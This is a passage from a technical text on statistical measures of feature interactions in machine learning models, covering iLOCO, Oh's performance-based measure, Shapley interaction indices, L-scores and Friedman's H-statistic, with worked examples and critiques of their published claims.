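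This affects how to read the simulations in the February 2025 preprint of iLOCO. Little and colleagues generated data with ten features, of which the first five had separate effects on the target. In two designs, features 1 and 2 interacted as a pair, and in another, the only interaction term was a product of features 1, 2 and 3. They ran each design 20 times and recorded how often the pair (1, 2) scored highest of all 45 pairs.

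In the designs with a pairwise interaction, iLOCO picked out the pair more often than three rival methods as the interaction grew stronger. In the design with the three-way product, Little and colleagues treat the pair (1, 2) as having no interaction, so a good method should rarely rank it first. The data-splitting version of iLOCO ranked it first about a quarter of the time, and they suggest that splitting the data made the scores less stable.

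The superset variance is a simpler explanation. A three-way product raises the scores of the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), and the design treats the three features alike. If the score detects the product, each of these pairs should rank first about a third of the time, which is close to what happened.

The preprint's other version of iLOCO uses a minipatch ensemble, which averages many models, each trained on a small random subset of rows and features. This version almost never ranked the pair (1, 2) first, which the preprint presents as better specificity. But each model was trained on only two of the ten features, and an average of two-feature functions cannot contain a three-way interaction. The result probably reflects this limit on the ensemble, so it is weak evidence that the score ignores larger interactions.

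### Proposition 1 in the 2025 preprint

The preprint interprets the score differently. According to its Proposition 1, when the error is one minus the prediction, the iLOCO score of a pair equals $g_{jk}$, the pair's term in the functional ANOVA decomposition (written $f_{jk}$ earlier).

The argument works because this error is linear in the prediction. If we remove feature $j$, the prediction for a row loses every term that contains $j$, and the error rises by the sum of those terms. The same steps as before then give a score for the row of

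$$G_{jk}(x) = \sum_{T \supseteq \{j,k\}} g_T(x).$$

If no larger interaction includes the pair, this is $g_{jk}(x)$, as in the proposition. Otherwise, the terms for those larger interactions remain in the score. The preprint's proof has a slip in the step that removes both features. It subtracts $g_j$, $g_k$ and $g_{jk}$ but keeps terms such as $g_{j\ell}$, which a model without $j$ cannot have. The result holds once we subtract those terms too, as the preprint does in its squared-error calculation.

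The more serious limit is that the result holds for each row, but the score is an average over rows. A functional ANOVA term varies with the features and averages to zero. So if "the prediction" means the probability of one fixed class, the expected iLOCO score is zero for every pair of independent features, however strongly they interact.

The formula gives a usable score if the prediction means the probability of the class that actually occurred. For a row in class 1, the score is then $G_{jk}(x)$, and for a row in class 0 it is $-G_{jk}(x)$. If $\mu(x)$ is the true probability of class 1, the average score at $x$ is $(2\mu(x) - 1)\,G_{jk}(x)$. Since $G_{jk}$ averages to zero and is uncorrelated with all the other terms of $\mu$, the average over $x$ is

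$$2\,E[\mu(X)\,G_{jk}(X)] = 2\sum_{T \supseteq \{j,k\}} V_T.$$

This is twice the superset variance if the reduced models predict the true class probabilities given the features they keep. The AND function shows the difference between the three errors on each of its four equally likely rows.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | One minus probability of class 1 | One minus probability of the observed class | Squared error |
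|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/16 |
| 0 | 1 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/16 |
| Average | | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Under squared error, individual rows can also have negative scores even though the average cannot. In the preprint, the squared-error score for a single row expands to $g_{jk}^2$, plus a term that multiplies $g_{jk}$ by the noise and others that multiply terms containing only $j$ by terms containing only $k$. With independent features and a perfect model, all of these products average to zero, so the expected score is the variance of $g_{jk}$, or the superset variance if there are larger interactions. Squared error therefore gives the score a clearer meaning than Proposition 1 does. The score measures the size of an interaction, while $g_{jk}(x)$ gives its direction at a particular point.

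The objection about larger interactions applies only to the preprint's wording. Allen (2025) restated the theorem in *Inference for Interpretable Machine Learning*, the slides for a May 2025 talk. In this version, the score equals the contribution of all terms that contain the pair's interaction. That agrees with the derivation above if "contribution" means variance under squared error. Little and colleagues published the journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

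The restatement does not specify which error the score uses, but Allen's advice to read a positive score as an important interaction depends on that choice. For independent features, the advice is sound with squared error. It is also sound with one minus the probability of the observed class, if the models predict true probabilities. It fails if the error uses the probability of a fixed class, because positive and negative rows then cancel.

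### Oh's performance-based measure

Six years before iLOCO, Oh (2019) proposed a measure with almost the same formula, and released R code for it under the name *Prediction performance based feature interaction*. The measure starts from $\text{Err}(j)$, the permutation importance of feature $j$ measured as a loss in performance. Performance means accuracy for classification and root mean squared error for regression, though other measures would also work. Oh averaged the results of ten shuffles. The interaction between two features is

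$$\text{Interact}(j,k) = \text{Err}(\{j,k\}) - \big(\text{Err}(j) + \text{Err}(k)\big).$$

This is iLOCO with the sign reversed, and with masking in place of retraining.

The reversed sign matters because Oh interprets a positive value as two features working together to improve prediction, and a negative value as two features whose combination makes prediction worse. This is backwards for a perfect model of XOR. Shuffling either bit or both cuts accuracy from 1 to 1/2, so Oh's measure is 1/2 − (1/2 + 1/2) = −1/2. That is a strong "negative interaction", although the bits predict nothing unless the model combines them. For AND, the accuracy loss is 1/4 for each bit and 3/8 for both, which gives −1/8. These values are minus two times the iLOCO scores under squared error. The factor of two comes from masking the features by shuffling, and squared error equals zero-one error when predictions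 are 0 or 1.

Root mean squared error creates a further problem, because variances add but their square roots do not. Suppose an additive model has two independent features and a noise variance of 1, and shuffling either feature adds 3 to the mean squared error. The root mean squared error rises from 1 to 2 when one feature is shuffled and to $\sqrt 7 \approx 2.65$ when both are. Oh's measure is then 1.65 − 1 − 1 = −0.35, even though the model has no interaction. The same calculation with mean squared error gives zero.

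Oh tried the measure on two standard datasets, measuring performance on the same rows used to fit the model. For 768 patients in a diabetes dataset, a decision tree built with the C5.0 algorithm had an accuracy of 0.811. Shuffling glucose lowered it by 0.150, the largest drop for any feature. Body mass had the strongest interaction with glucose, at 0.030, meaning that shuffling both features lowered accuracy by 0.030 more than the sum of the two separate drops. By iLOCO's convention this score is −0.030, and Allen takes a negative score to suggest that two important features are correlated but do not interact. Age, insulin and blood pressure scored zero both alone and in pairs. A tree rebuilt without them had an accuracy of about 0.80, so they added little to the model.

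The other dataset covers house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston. The model was an ordinary linear regression with a root mean squared error of 4.679. A linear regression without product terms is additive, so none of its features interact. Oh nevertheless found both positive and negative interactions. For example, the share of lower-status residents interacted positively with the number of rooms and negatively with distance to employment centres and access to highways.

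A negative value of this measure is no reason to expect that dropping a feature will help. Oh suggested considering the removal of those last two features, distance and highway access, to reduce the model's error. But both are among the important predictors in Oh's results, and removing a column from a least-squares regression can never reduce its error on the training rows.

For example, shuffling the crime rate raised the root mean squared error by 0.183, shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised it by 0.257, and shuffling both raised it by 0.466. The interaction is 0.466 − 0.183 − 0.257 = 0.027, which Oh took to mean that combining the two features helps to predict prices. In mean squared error, which removes the effect of the square root, the increases are 1.74 for crime, 2.47 for zoning and 4.58 for both, so the joint increase still exceeds the sum of the separate increases,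 by 0.37.

For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_j$ and $\beta_k$, such an excess comes from correlation between the features. If we shuffle the two columns separately, the joint increase in mean squared error exceeds the sum of the single increases by $2\beta_j\beta_k\operatorname{Cov}(X_j, X_k)$ on average. If we apply the same shuffle to both columns, the excess is twice as large. In the Boston data, the regression gives crime a negative coefficient and zoning a positive one, and tracts with more large-lot zoning have less crime. The excess is therefore positive, and the measure indicates an interaction between two features that the model only adds together.

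## Inclusion-exclusion for three or more features

The functions $z_1z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_3$ and $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1z_2z_3$ have identical pair scores, and they differ only in the error without all three features. The score for a triple brings that error in:

$$\text{iLOCO}_{jkl} = \Delta_j + \Delta_k + \Delta_l - \Delta_{jk} - \Delta_{jl} - \Delta_{kl} + \Delta_{jkl}.$$

In both functions, each single difference is 2 and each pair difference is 3. The triple difference is 3 in the first function and 4 in the second, so their scores are 6 − 9 + 3 = 0 and 6 − 9 + 4 = 1. The second score equals the variance of that function's three-way product.

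The triple score is the amount by which the pair score of two features falls when the third is unavailable. If we leave out feature $l$ from the start, the pair score of $j$ and $k$ is $\Delta_{jl} + \Delta_{kl} - \Delta_{jkl} - \Delta_l$. Subtracting this from the ordinary pair score gives the triple score, which is the same whichever of the three features we treat as the third.

Suppose the premium for a house being both big and well placed is 100,000 when the house is new and 40,000 when it is old, all eight kinds of house are equally common, and the predictions are exact. With prices in thousands, the pair score of size and location is $(100/4)^2 = 625$ among new houses and $(40/4)^2 = 100$ among old ones, or 362.5 on average. A model without age as an input can only use the average premium of 70, which gives a pair score of $(70/4)^2 = 306.25$. The triple score is $362.5 - 306.25 = 56.25$.

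### The general formula

For a group $S$ of any size, the score is

$$\text{iLOCO}_S = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|T|+1} \Delta_T.$$

Single differences have a plus sign, pair differences a minus sign, triple differences a plus sign, and so on. For one feature the formula gives LOCO. With squared error, independent features and the best possible models, it gives the superset variance of $S$:

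$$\text{iLOCO}_S = \sum_{U \supseteq S} V_U.$$

$\Delta_T$ is the sum of $V_U$ over every set $U$ that shares a feature with $T$, so we can prove this by adding up, for each $U$, the signs with which $V_U$ enters the score. The count uses the fact that a non-empty set has as many subsets of even size as of odd size, because adding or removing one fixed element pairs them up.

By this fact, the signs $(-1)^{|T|+1}$ add up to zero over all subsets $T$ of $S$, including the empty one. If $U$ lacks some feature of $S$, then $S \setminus U$ is non-empty, so the signs of its subsets also add up to zero. These are the subsets of $S$ that share nothing with $U$, so the signs of the others must add up to zero too, and $V_U$ drops out. If $U$ contains all of $S$, only the empty set shares nothing with $U$. Its sign is −1, so the signs of the other subsets add up to +1, and $V_U$ enters exactly once.

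The formula for the pair score as an expected square generalises too. Let $X_T'$ be fresh draws of the features in $T$. Then

$$\text{iLOCO}_S = \frac{1}{2^{|S|}}\, E\Big[\Big(\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|T|} \mu(X_T', X_{\setminus T})\Big)^2\Big].$$

For the houses, the two draws differ in all of size, location and age an eighth of the time, and the alternating sum is then plus or minus 60, the difference between the two premiums. The expected square is 3,600/8 = 450, and dividing by 8 gives 56.25, as before. Under the same assumptions, the score of a group of any size therefore cannot be negative.

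### The sign in Definition 2

The 2025 preprint of iLOCO gives a different general formula in its Definition 2:

$$\text{iLOCO}_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} \Delta_T.$$

Definition 2 agrees with the formula above for a triple, but for a pair it gives $\Delta_{jk} - \Delta_j - \Delta_k$, the negative of the preprint's pair score. The two formulas differ by a factor of $(-1)^{|S|+1}$, so Definition 2 reverses the sign of the score for every group with an even number of features. Allen's May 2025 slides contain the same two incompatible formulas.

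The preprint's simulations are unaffected, because they use the pair formula for pairs and otherwise cover only triples. But for groups of four, Definition 2 would give the strongest four-way interactions the most negative scores. Since Allen reads negative scores as correlation without interaction, a user could conclude that these features don't interact. Readers can quickly check any statement of the formula, including the one in the journal version that Little and colleagues published in 2026, by setting $S$ to a pair.

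The sign in Definition 2 would be correct if $\Delta_T$ measured the accuracy gained by adding the features in $T$ to a model that has none. Let $W(T)$ be the variance that the best model with only the features in $T$ can explain. With independent features, $W(T)$ is the sum of $V_U$ over all non-empty sets $U$ inside $T$, and

$$V_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, W(T).$$

For a pair this is $W(\{j,k\}) - W(\{j\}) - W(\{k\})$, which is positive for an interaction.

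### Recovering the pure term

To isolate $V_S$, we can subtract the larger interactions using the scores of larger groups:

$$V_S = \sum_{U \supseteq S} (-1)^{|U|-|S|}\, \text{iLOCO}_U.$$

With three features, $V_{12} = \text{iLOCO}_{12} - \text{iLOCO}_{123}$. With four, $V_{12} = \text{iLOCO}_{12} - \text{iLOCO}_{123} - \text{iLOCO}_{124} + \text{iLOCO}_{1234}$. We add the last score because subtracting both triple scores removes the four-way term twice. Without it, the estimate would be $V_{12} - V_{1234}$, which a strong four-way interaction could make negative.

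Estimation error is the other difficulty. The score of a group of $s$ features adds and subtracts the errors of $2^s$ models. If the estimate of each error is off by an independent amount with standard deviation $\tau$, the score is off by about $2^{s/2}\tau$, which is $2\tau$ for a pair, $2.8\tau$ for a triple and $5.7\tau$ for a group of five. The interaction often shrinks as the group grows. In the AND of $s$ fair bits, the score of the whole group is $1/4^s$, which is 1/16 for two bits, 1/64 for three and about 1/1,000 for five.

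Estimates of pure terms can be much noisier. With ten features, a pair belongs to 256 groups, counting the pair itself. If we estimated each group's score from its own freshly trained models, the error in $V_{12}$ would have a standard deviation of $162\tau$, 81 times that of the pair score.

If all the scores share one set of fitted models, almost all the terms cancel. For three features, $\text{iLOCO}_{12} - \text{iLOCO}_{123}$ reduces to $\Delta_{13} + \Delta_{23} - \Delta_3 - \Delta_{123}$, which depends only on models that lack feature 3. With any number of features, $V_{12}$ likewise depends only on four models, which use feature 1, feature 2, both or neither. We can therefore skip the larger groups and train those four models directly. But a model with two features out of ten usually leaves most of the target unexplained. Its error varies a lot from row to row, so measuring a small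 interaction takes more held-out rows.

Assuming independent errors is pessimistic when the models are evaluated on the same held-out rows, because their errors then rise and fall together and the alternating signs cancel part of this common movement. Aghilar and colleagues use the same idea for masking, evaluating the four coalitions of a pair difference on one batch of background values instead of four separate batches. They prove that this lowers the variance if the total covariance between losses is larger for coalitions that differ by one feature than for coalitions that differ by two, such as the empty coalition and the full pair.

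### Removing features or adding them

Whether we train on everything except a pair or on nothing but the pair is a choice of context, meaning the set $C$ of other features that the model can use. For any context, Aghilar and colleagues measure how much more feature $j$ lowers the loss when feature $i$ is present than when it is absent. This pair difference is

$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = \big[L(C \cup \{i\}) - L(C \cup \{i,j\})\big] - \big[L(C) - L(C \cup \{j\})\big],$$

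where $L$ is the coalition loss and its argument lists the features the model keeps. If $C$ contains all the other features, this is the masked version of the iLOCO score. If $C$ is empty, it compares a model that has nothing with one that has $i$, $j$ or both.

With retrained models, squared error and independent features, the pair difference in context $C$ is the sum of $V_U$ over all sets $U$ that contain the pair and whose other features are all in $C$. It is smallest in the empty context, where it equals the pair's own term, and largest in the full context, where it equals the superset variance. The functions from the earlier sections illustrate how much these two values can differ.

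| Function of three features | Pair score with the third feature available | Pair score without the third feature | Triple score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of bits 1 and 2, pair (1, 2) | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 |
| AND of three bits, any pair | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Three-bit XOR, any pair | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| $z_1z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_3$, any pair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_1z_2z_3$, any pair | 1 | 0 | 1 |

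On three-bit XOR, a search that starts from the empty set and adds pairs finds nothing, although the three bits together determine the target. A search that removes pairs from the full set flags all three pairs but doesn't show whether they reflect one triple or three separate pairs. Starting from the empty set is right for a biologist who wants to know whether two genes act together without a third, while starting from the full set is more relevant to deciding which measurements can be dropped from an existing dataset.

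Aghilar and colleagues avoid the choice by searching all contexts. They take the largest positive value of $\Delta_{ij}(C)$ as the pair's synergy and the size of its most negative value as the pair's redundancy. They applied this to ten attention heads in the language model GPT-2, on a task where the model completes a sentence with whichever of two names has not been repeated. With ten heads, they could evaluate all 1,024 coalitions. Pairs that combined an induction head, which continues patterns seen earlier in the text, with a head that suppresses the repeated name had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy (0.003). An induction head and a head that detects duplicated words had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, so either could replace the other.

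This approach overestimates synergy on average because it takes the maximum of many noisy estimates. With ten heads, each pair has 256 contexts, so some apparent synergy would arise even without an interaction.

### Shapley interaction indices

Another way to handle context is to average over it. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a player's average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join a game. In 1999, Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended the idea to the Shapley interaction index, which takes a weighted average of the pair difference over all contexts and also covers larger groups. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from 2008, has a version for three variables. Allen's slides call the iLOCO formula for larger groups the "first higher-order feature interaction metric". That is wrong, because both of these measures came earlier, though the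 formula may be the first based on leave-out errors.

In machine learning, these indices usually explain a single prediction. The value $v(C)$ is the model's average output when the features in $C$ have the row's own values and the others come from the background. The pair difference is

$$v(C \cup \{i,j\}) - v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{j\}) + v(C).$$

The signs are the opposite of those for losses because a larger $v$ means a larger output, not a larger error.

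For three-bit XOR, $v(C)$ is the actual output, 0 or 1, when $C$ contains all three bits, and 1/2 otherwise. The pair difference is 0 in the empty context and plus or minus 1/2 when the third bit is present. With three features, the Shapley interaction index gives each context half the weight, so every pair scores 1/4 on rows where the output is 1 and −1/4 on rows where it is 0.

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are newer indices in the same family. Their scores for single features and groups add up to the difference between the row's prediction and the average prediction. Aghilar and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that both indices return zero for every pair in three-bit XOR, while the Shapley interaction index returns ±1/4. The theorem assumes independent fair bits, a uniform background, squared loss and a model that computes XOR exactly. They argue that both results are misleading because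 zero hides the interaction and ±1/4 attributes a three-way effect to pairs.

The zeros depend on a setting that the theorem doesn't state. A user of Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap chooses the largest group size that receives a score. If triples receive scores, the triple in XOR gets the whole effect of ±1/2 and the pairs get zero, as in the theorem. If the user stops at pairs, as is usual, the scores must still add up to ±1/2. Shapley-Taylor then gives each pair ±1/6. Faith-Shap, which fits the scores by weighted least squares, gives each pair ±1/4 and each single bit ∓1/12.

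The theorem is also less general than the paper's abstract suggests. Aghilar and colleagues note that it is an exact result for three-bit XOR, not a universal impossibility. They say the same problem arises when all of a function's interactions involve three or more features, and that other cases need their own analysis. The theorem also does not apply to scores for triples, which correctly identify the interaction in XOR.

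Their alternative describes each feature with three numbers based on how much it reduces the loss in different contexts. Uniqueness is the smallest reduction in any context. Redundancy is the reduction when the feature is used alone minus the smallest reduction. Synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction when the feature is used alone. In three-bit XOR, a bit reduces the masked loss by 1/2 when the other two are present and by 0 otherwise, so its uniqueness, redundancy and synergy are 0, 0 and 1/2.

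This profile shows that the bits work only in combination, but part of its advantage comes from measuring loss instead of the prediction. The Shapley interaction index is +1/4 on every row when applied to the negative of the masked loss, so its sign no longer changes with the output. Unlike the triple score, the profile doesn't distinguish an interaction between two features from one among three, because each bit in two-bit XOR also has the values 0, 0 and 1/2.

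To test the theorem on fitted models, Aghilar and colleagues trained small neural networks on three-bit XOR with an irrelevant fourth feature, using five random seeds. By their measure, their method recovered 320 times as much signal as Shapley-Taylor, 412 times as much as Faith-Shap and 411 times as much as the Shapley interaction index. The last two ratios are almost equal, although under the theorem one index is zero and the other is ±1/4. This may be because +1/4 and −1/4 cancel when averaged over rows. If so, the large ratios partly reflect the averaging and are weak evidence about the indices themselves.

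A second test used eight continuous features with a known three-way structure. The estimated uniqueness correlated with the true values at 0.98, and the estimated pair synergy at 0.91. The rank correlations were lower (0.58 and 0.55), which Aghilar and colleagues attribute to ties, since the true roles take only two values.

### Random sequential additions

A feature's contribution can change depending on which features are already present, and averaging hides this change. Shamail and McWhite (2025), in *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions*, use the change to detect interactions. They start with no features, add them one at a time in random order, and record how much each addition lowers the mean squared error. The average of a feature's contributions over all orders would be its Shapley value.

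For a pair of features A and B, each order of adding the features gives one point in a plot, with A's contribution on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. The points form two groups, depending on whether A or B was added first. If A and B are redundant, only the first one added contributes, so the points with A first lie along the horizontal axis and those with B first lie along the vertical. If they work only in combination, only the second one added contributes, and the two groups switch axes.

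The L-score condenses this pattern into one number:

$$L = \tfrac12\, s_A s_B (h_A - h_B),$$

where the subscript marks the feature that came first. The term $h = \cos 2\theta$ depends on the angle $\theta$ of the cloud's longest direction, and is 1 for a horizontal cloud, 0 for a diagonal one and −1 for a vertical one. The term $s = r/(1+r)$ measures how narrow the cloud is, where $r$ is the ratio of its variance along the longest direction to its variance across it. The score runs from −1 for perfect synergy to +1 for perfect redundancy, and values near 0 are meant to indicate independence. Its sign is therefore the opposite of iLOCO's, where an interaction is positive.

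Shamail and McWhite describe an exhaustive version that tries every order of the features and another that reduces computation by sampling a number of orders proportional to the number of features. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders. But if the error depends only on which features are present, there are only 1,024 sets to evaluate, so the exhaustive version needs far fewer models than there are orders.

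One test of the method used synthetic data with irrelevant features added. The L-score of $x_1$ and $x_2$ was strongly negative when they were synergistic (the target was $x_1^3x_2$ plus noise) and strongly positive when they were redundant (the target was $x_1$, and $x_2$ was $x_1^3$ plus noise). On the same data, Pearson correlation and mutual information detected only the redundancy, while SHAP interaction values, which are based on the Shapley interaction index, detected only the synergy.

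For a target equal to $x_1x_2x_3$, all three pairs had an L-score of about −0.7. The error fell substantially only when the third feature was added, regardless of order. Shamail and McWhite conclude that pairwise L-scores reveal higher-order interactions without terms for larger groups.

The evidence doesn't establish that conclusion, because a triple is only one of the structures that connect three pairs. Another is $z_1z_2 + z_1z_3 + z_2z_3$. With perfect models, the first feature added reduces the error by 0, the second by 1 and the third by 2. When A comes before B, the possible points are (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), which are equally likely and spread out along the diagonal. The points also spread out along the diagonal when B comes first. Both values of $h$ are therefore 0, and so is the L-score of every pair. On this scale, those scores mean that the three features are independent,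 although every pair interacts.

This happens because the score uses the direction in which the points spread and ignores where they lie. In this example, B contributes more than A whenever B comes second, which indicates synergy, but the spread along the diagonal hides it. For this function, the pair scores from left-out errors are all 1, with or without the third feature, and the triple score is 0.

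## Partial dependence and Friedman's H-statistic

Leave-out scores compare prediction errors, so they need rows with known outcomes. Friedman's H-statistic needs only a fitted model and some rows of features, because it measures how far the model's average output is from a sum of separate effects. The two approaches differ most when three or more features interact, and when a model contains an interaction that does not improve its predictions.

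### Partial dependence

The partial dependence of a model on a set of features is its average output when we hold those features at given values and let the others vary as they do in the data. Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001. For a model $F$ and a feature set $S$,

$$F_S(x_S) = E\big[F(x_S, X_{\setminus S})\big].$$

To estimate it, we copy the dataset, set the columns in $S$ to the chosen values in every row, run the model on the copy and average the predictions:

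$$\hat F_S(x_S) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n F(x_S, x_{i\setminus S}).$$

This uses the same kind of artificial rows as masking, but it averages the model's outputs and never compares them with the target.

In the house-price model with the interaction, the partial dependence on size is (400 + 250)/2 = 325 for a big house and (200 + 150)/2 = 175 for a small one, in thousands. The partial dependence on location is 300 for a good location and 200 for a bad one. These averages do not show that size matters more in a good location. To see that, we need the joint partial dependence on both features, which in this model is the table of four prices.

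### The three H-statistics

Friedman and Popescu turned this comparison into a statistic. They first subtract the mean from every partial dependence function, so that each one averages to zero. If features $j$ and $k$ do not interact, then $F_{jk}(x_j, x_k) = F_j(x_j) + F_k(x_k)$. Let $D_{jk} = \hat F_{jk} - \hat F_j - \hat F_k$ be the departure from this equation, estimated from the data. The pairwise statistic adds up its square over the rows, as a fraction of the joint effect:

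$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i D_{jk}(x_i)^2}{\sum_i \hat F_{jk}(x_i)^2}.$$

For the AND of two fair bits, the average output is 1/4. The partial dependence on either bit is 0 when the bit is 0 and 1/2 when it is 1. Subtracting the mean gives −1/4 and 1/4.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $F_{12}$ | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | $F_{12} - F_1 - F_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
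| 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The squared values in the last column sum to 1/4 and those in the $F_{12}$ column sum to 3/4, so $H_{12}^2 = 1/3$. Some papers and packages report the square root instead, which is 0.58 here.

The one-against-all statistic tests whether feature $j$ interacts with anything. It compares the full model, also centred, with the sum of the partial dependence on $j$ and the partial dependence on all the other features:

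$$H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[F(x_i) - \hat F_j(x_{ij}) - \hat F_{\setminus j}(x_{i\setminus j})\big]^2}{\sum_i F^2(x_i)}.$$

For three features, we remove everything that the pairs and single features explain. With the arguments left out for brevity,

$$H_{jkl}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[\hat F_{jkl} - \hat F_{jk} - \hat F_{jl} - \hat F_{kl} + \hat F_j + \hat F_k + \hat F_l\big]^2}{\sum_i \hat F_{jkl}^2}.$$

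Friedman and Popescu did not use the functional ANOVA decomposition to derive these formulas, but when the features are independent the differences in the numerators are sums of its terms. If we also know the partial dependence functions exactly, then

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{V_{jk}}{V_j + V_k + V_{jk}}, \qquad H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_{T \ni j,\ |T| \ge 2} V_T}{\operatorname{Var}(F)}, \qquad H_{jkl}^2 = \frac{V_{jkl}}{\sum_{\emptyset \ne T \subseteq \{j,k,l\}} V_T}.$$

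For the house prices, $H^2$ is 625/8,750, or about 0.07, so the interaction accounts for about 7% of the joint effect of size and location. A value of 1 means that the whole joint effect is interaction, as in XOR. One sentence in the textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* mistakenly gives the value as 1 when the separate partial dependence functions explain all the variance. The correct value in that case is 0.

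The R package *hstats* adds a whole-model statistic, which measures the share of the variance in the model's predictions that all the single-feature effects together leave unexplained. In the package's example, a boosted-tree model of about 14,000 house sales in Miami-Dade County, this share is 0.10. Age and distance to the ocean interact strongly in that model, with the effect of age weakening towards the coast.

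For a classifier, H depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the log-odds of a class start at −4, and each of two fair bits adds 2 when it is 1. The model is additive in log-odds, so H is zero on that scale. On the probability scale, the four predictions are 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, and $H^2$ is 0.14. The textbook chapter applies H to probabilities, while *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021) uses log-odds.

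### Pairs with almost no effect

Because $H_{jk}^2$ is a fraction of the pair's own joint effect, it can be large when that effect is tiny. Suppose a model contains the term $0.01\,z_8z_9$, where each of the two features is +1 or −1 with equal probability and appears nowhere else in the model. Their $H^2$ is 1, the same as for XOR, although the term moves each prediction by only 0.01. Friedman and Popescu therefore recommended using the pairwise formula to find every interaction, however weak, and replacing its denominator with the variance of the whole model's output to find only influential ones.

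The problem is easy to run into. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, tried H on a standard benchmark with ten independent features, uniform between 0 and 1. The target is

$$Y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20(x_3 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \epsilon,$$

so $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the only features that interact, and the last five features are irrelevant. They fitted boosted trees to 500 rows. The pairs with the highest H were $(x_8, x_9)$ and $(x_7, x_{10})$, which have no effect on the target at all.

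Even with a perfect model, the exact value of $H_{12}^2$ for the true pair is only 0.16, because most of the variation in $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)$ comes from the separate effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$. If a boosted model has fitted a little noise with $x_8$ and $x_9$, their $H^2$ can easily be higher, because fitted noise need not be additive.

Inglis and colleagues repeated the test with a random forest and 1,000 rows. H did detect the true pair, but it also showed many strong interactions among the irrelevant features. They then dropped the denominator and used the root mean square of $D_{jk}$, the departure from additivity,

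$$\sqrt{\frac1n \sum_i D_{jk}(x_i)^2},$$

and most of the spurious interactions disappeared. This unnormalised version has the units of the target. For the exact benchmark function it is 1.3 for the true pair, while the function itself has a standard deviation of 4.9. The textbook chapter recommends the same remedy, but its formula leaves out the factor $1/n$, so its values grow with the number of rows.

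The unnormalised version still needs a check against a plot. Inglis and colleagues applied it to a boosted-tree model of cervical cancer and found a moderately high value for the interaction between number of sexually transmitted diseases and number of sexual partners. The joint partial dependence of the two features was flat, with no visible interaction. The high value may be due to sampling error, since the calculation used 30 randomly chosen rows. Correlated features can also produce high values without an interaction, and removing the denominator does not prevent this.

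Greenwell and colleagues proposed a different measure. They rate a single feature by the standard deviation of its partial dependence curve, since a flat curve means that the feature has little average effect. For a pair, the calculation is:

1. Compute the joint partial dependence on a grid of values of $x_j$ and $x_k$.
2. For each value of $x_k$, take the standard deviation of the joint partial dependence as $x_j$ varies.
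3. Take the standard deviation of those results across the values of $x_k$.
4. Repeat with the features swapped, and average the two numbers.

If the features do not interact, changing $x_k$ shifts the curve for $x_j$ up or down without changing its spread, so the measure is zero. On the benchmark, it ranked $(x_1, x_2)$ first for both the boosted trees and a neural network.

However, the measure can also be zero when the features do interact. In XOR, the output rises from 0 to 1 with $x_1$ when $x_2 = 0$ and falls from 1 to 0 when $x_2 = 1$. The two standard deviations are equal, so the measure is zero even though XOR is a pure interaction. The measure detects changes in the size of a feature's effect but does not detect changes that affect only its direction, so it is a poor replacement for H despite its better result on the benchmark.

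### What H looks like without an interaction

Even if the target has no interactions, H is rarely exactly zero for a fitted model, because the model fits some of the noise. Friedman and Popescu estimate how large it would be with a parametric bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on artificial data that contain no interactions:

1. Fit an additive model $F_A$ to the original data. With tree-based models, limiting every tree to one split achieves this.
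2. Give each row an artificial outcome, $\tilde y_i = F_A(x_i) + \big(y_{p(i)} - F_A(x_{p(i)})\big)$, where $p$ is a random reordering of the rows. This is the additive prediction plus the residual of a randomly chosen row.
3. Fit the full model to the artificial data, with the same settings as before, and compute its H-statistics.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then compare the original H with the mean and standard deviation of the artificial ones.

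For two-class problems, step 2 draws each class at random with the probability that the additive model predicts.

The artificial data keep the joint distribution of the features and the additive effects. If irrelevant pairs have high H-values because their denominators are small, they should tend to have high values in the artificial data too, so subtracting the mean of those values removes much of the problem. Greenwell and colleagues ranked pairs by raw H. Their result is a good reason to avoid that ranking, but it is weaker evidence against H with the bootstrap.

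When the data contain strong interactions, the additive model cannot fit them, so they end up in the residuals, and step 2 of the bootstrap scatters them over the rows as extra noise. This probably makes the artificial H-values too high and real but weak interactions harder to detect.

The test works for any learning algorithm that we can run again on new outcomes. It requires fitting a version without the interaction, which according to the textbook chapter makes it specific to certain models. That is too pessimistic because, as Friedman and Popescu point out, other techniques can supply the additive model.

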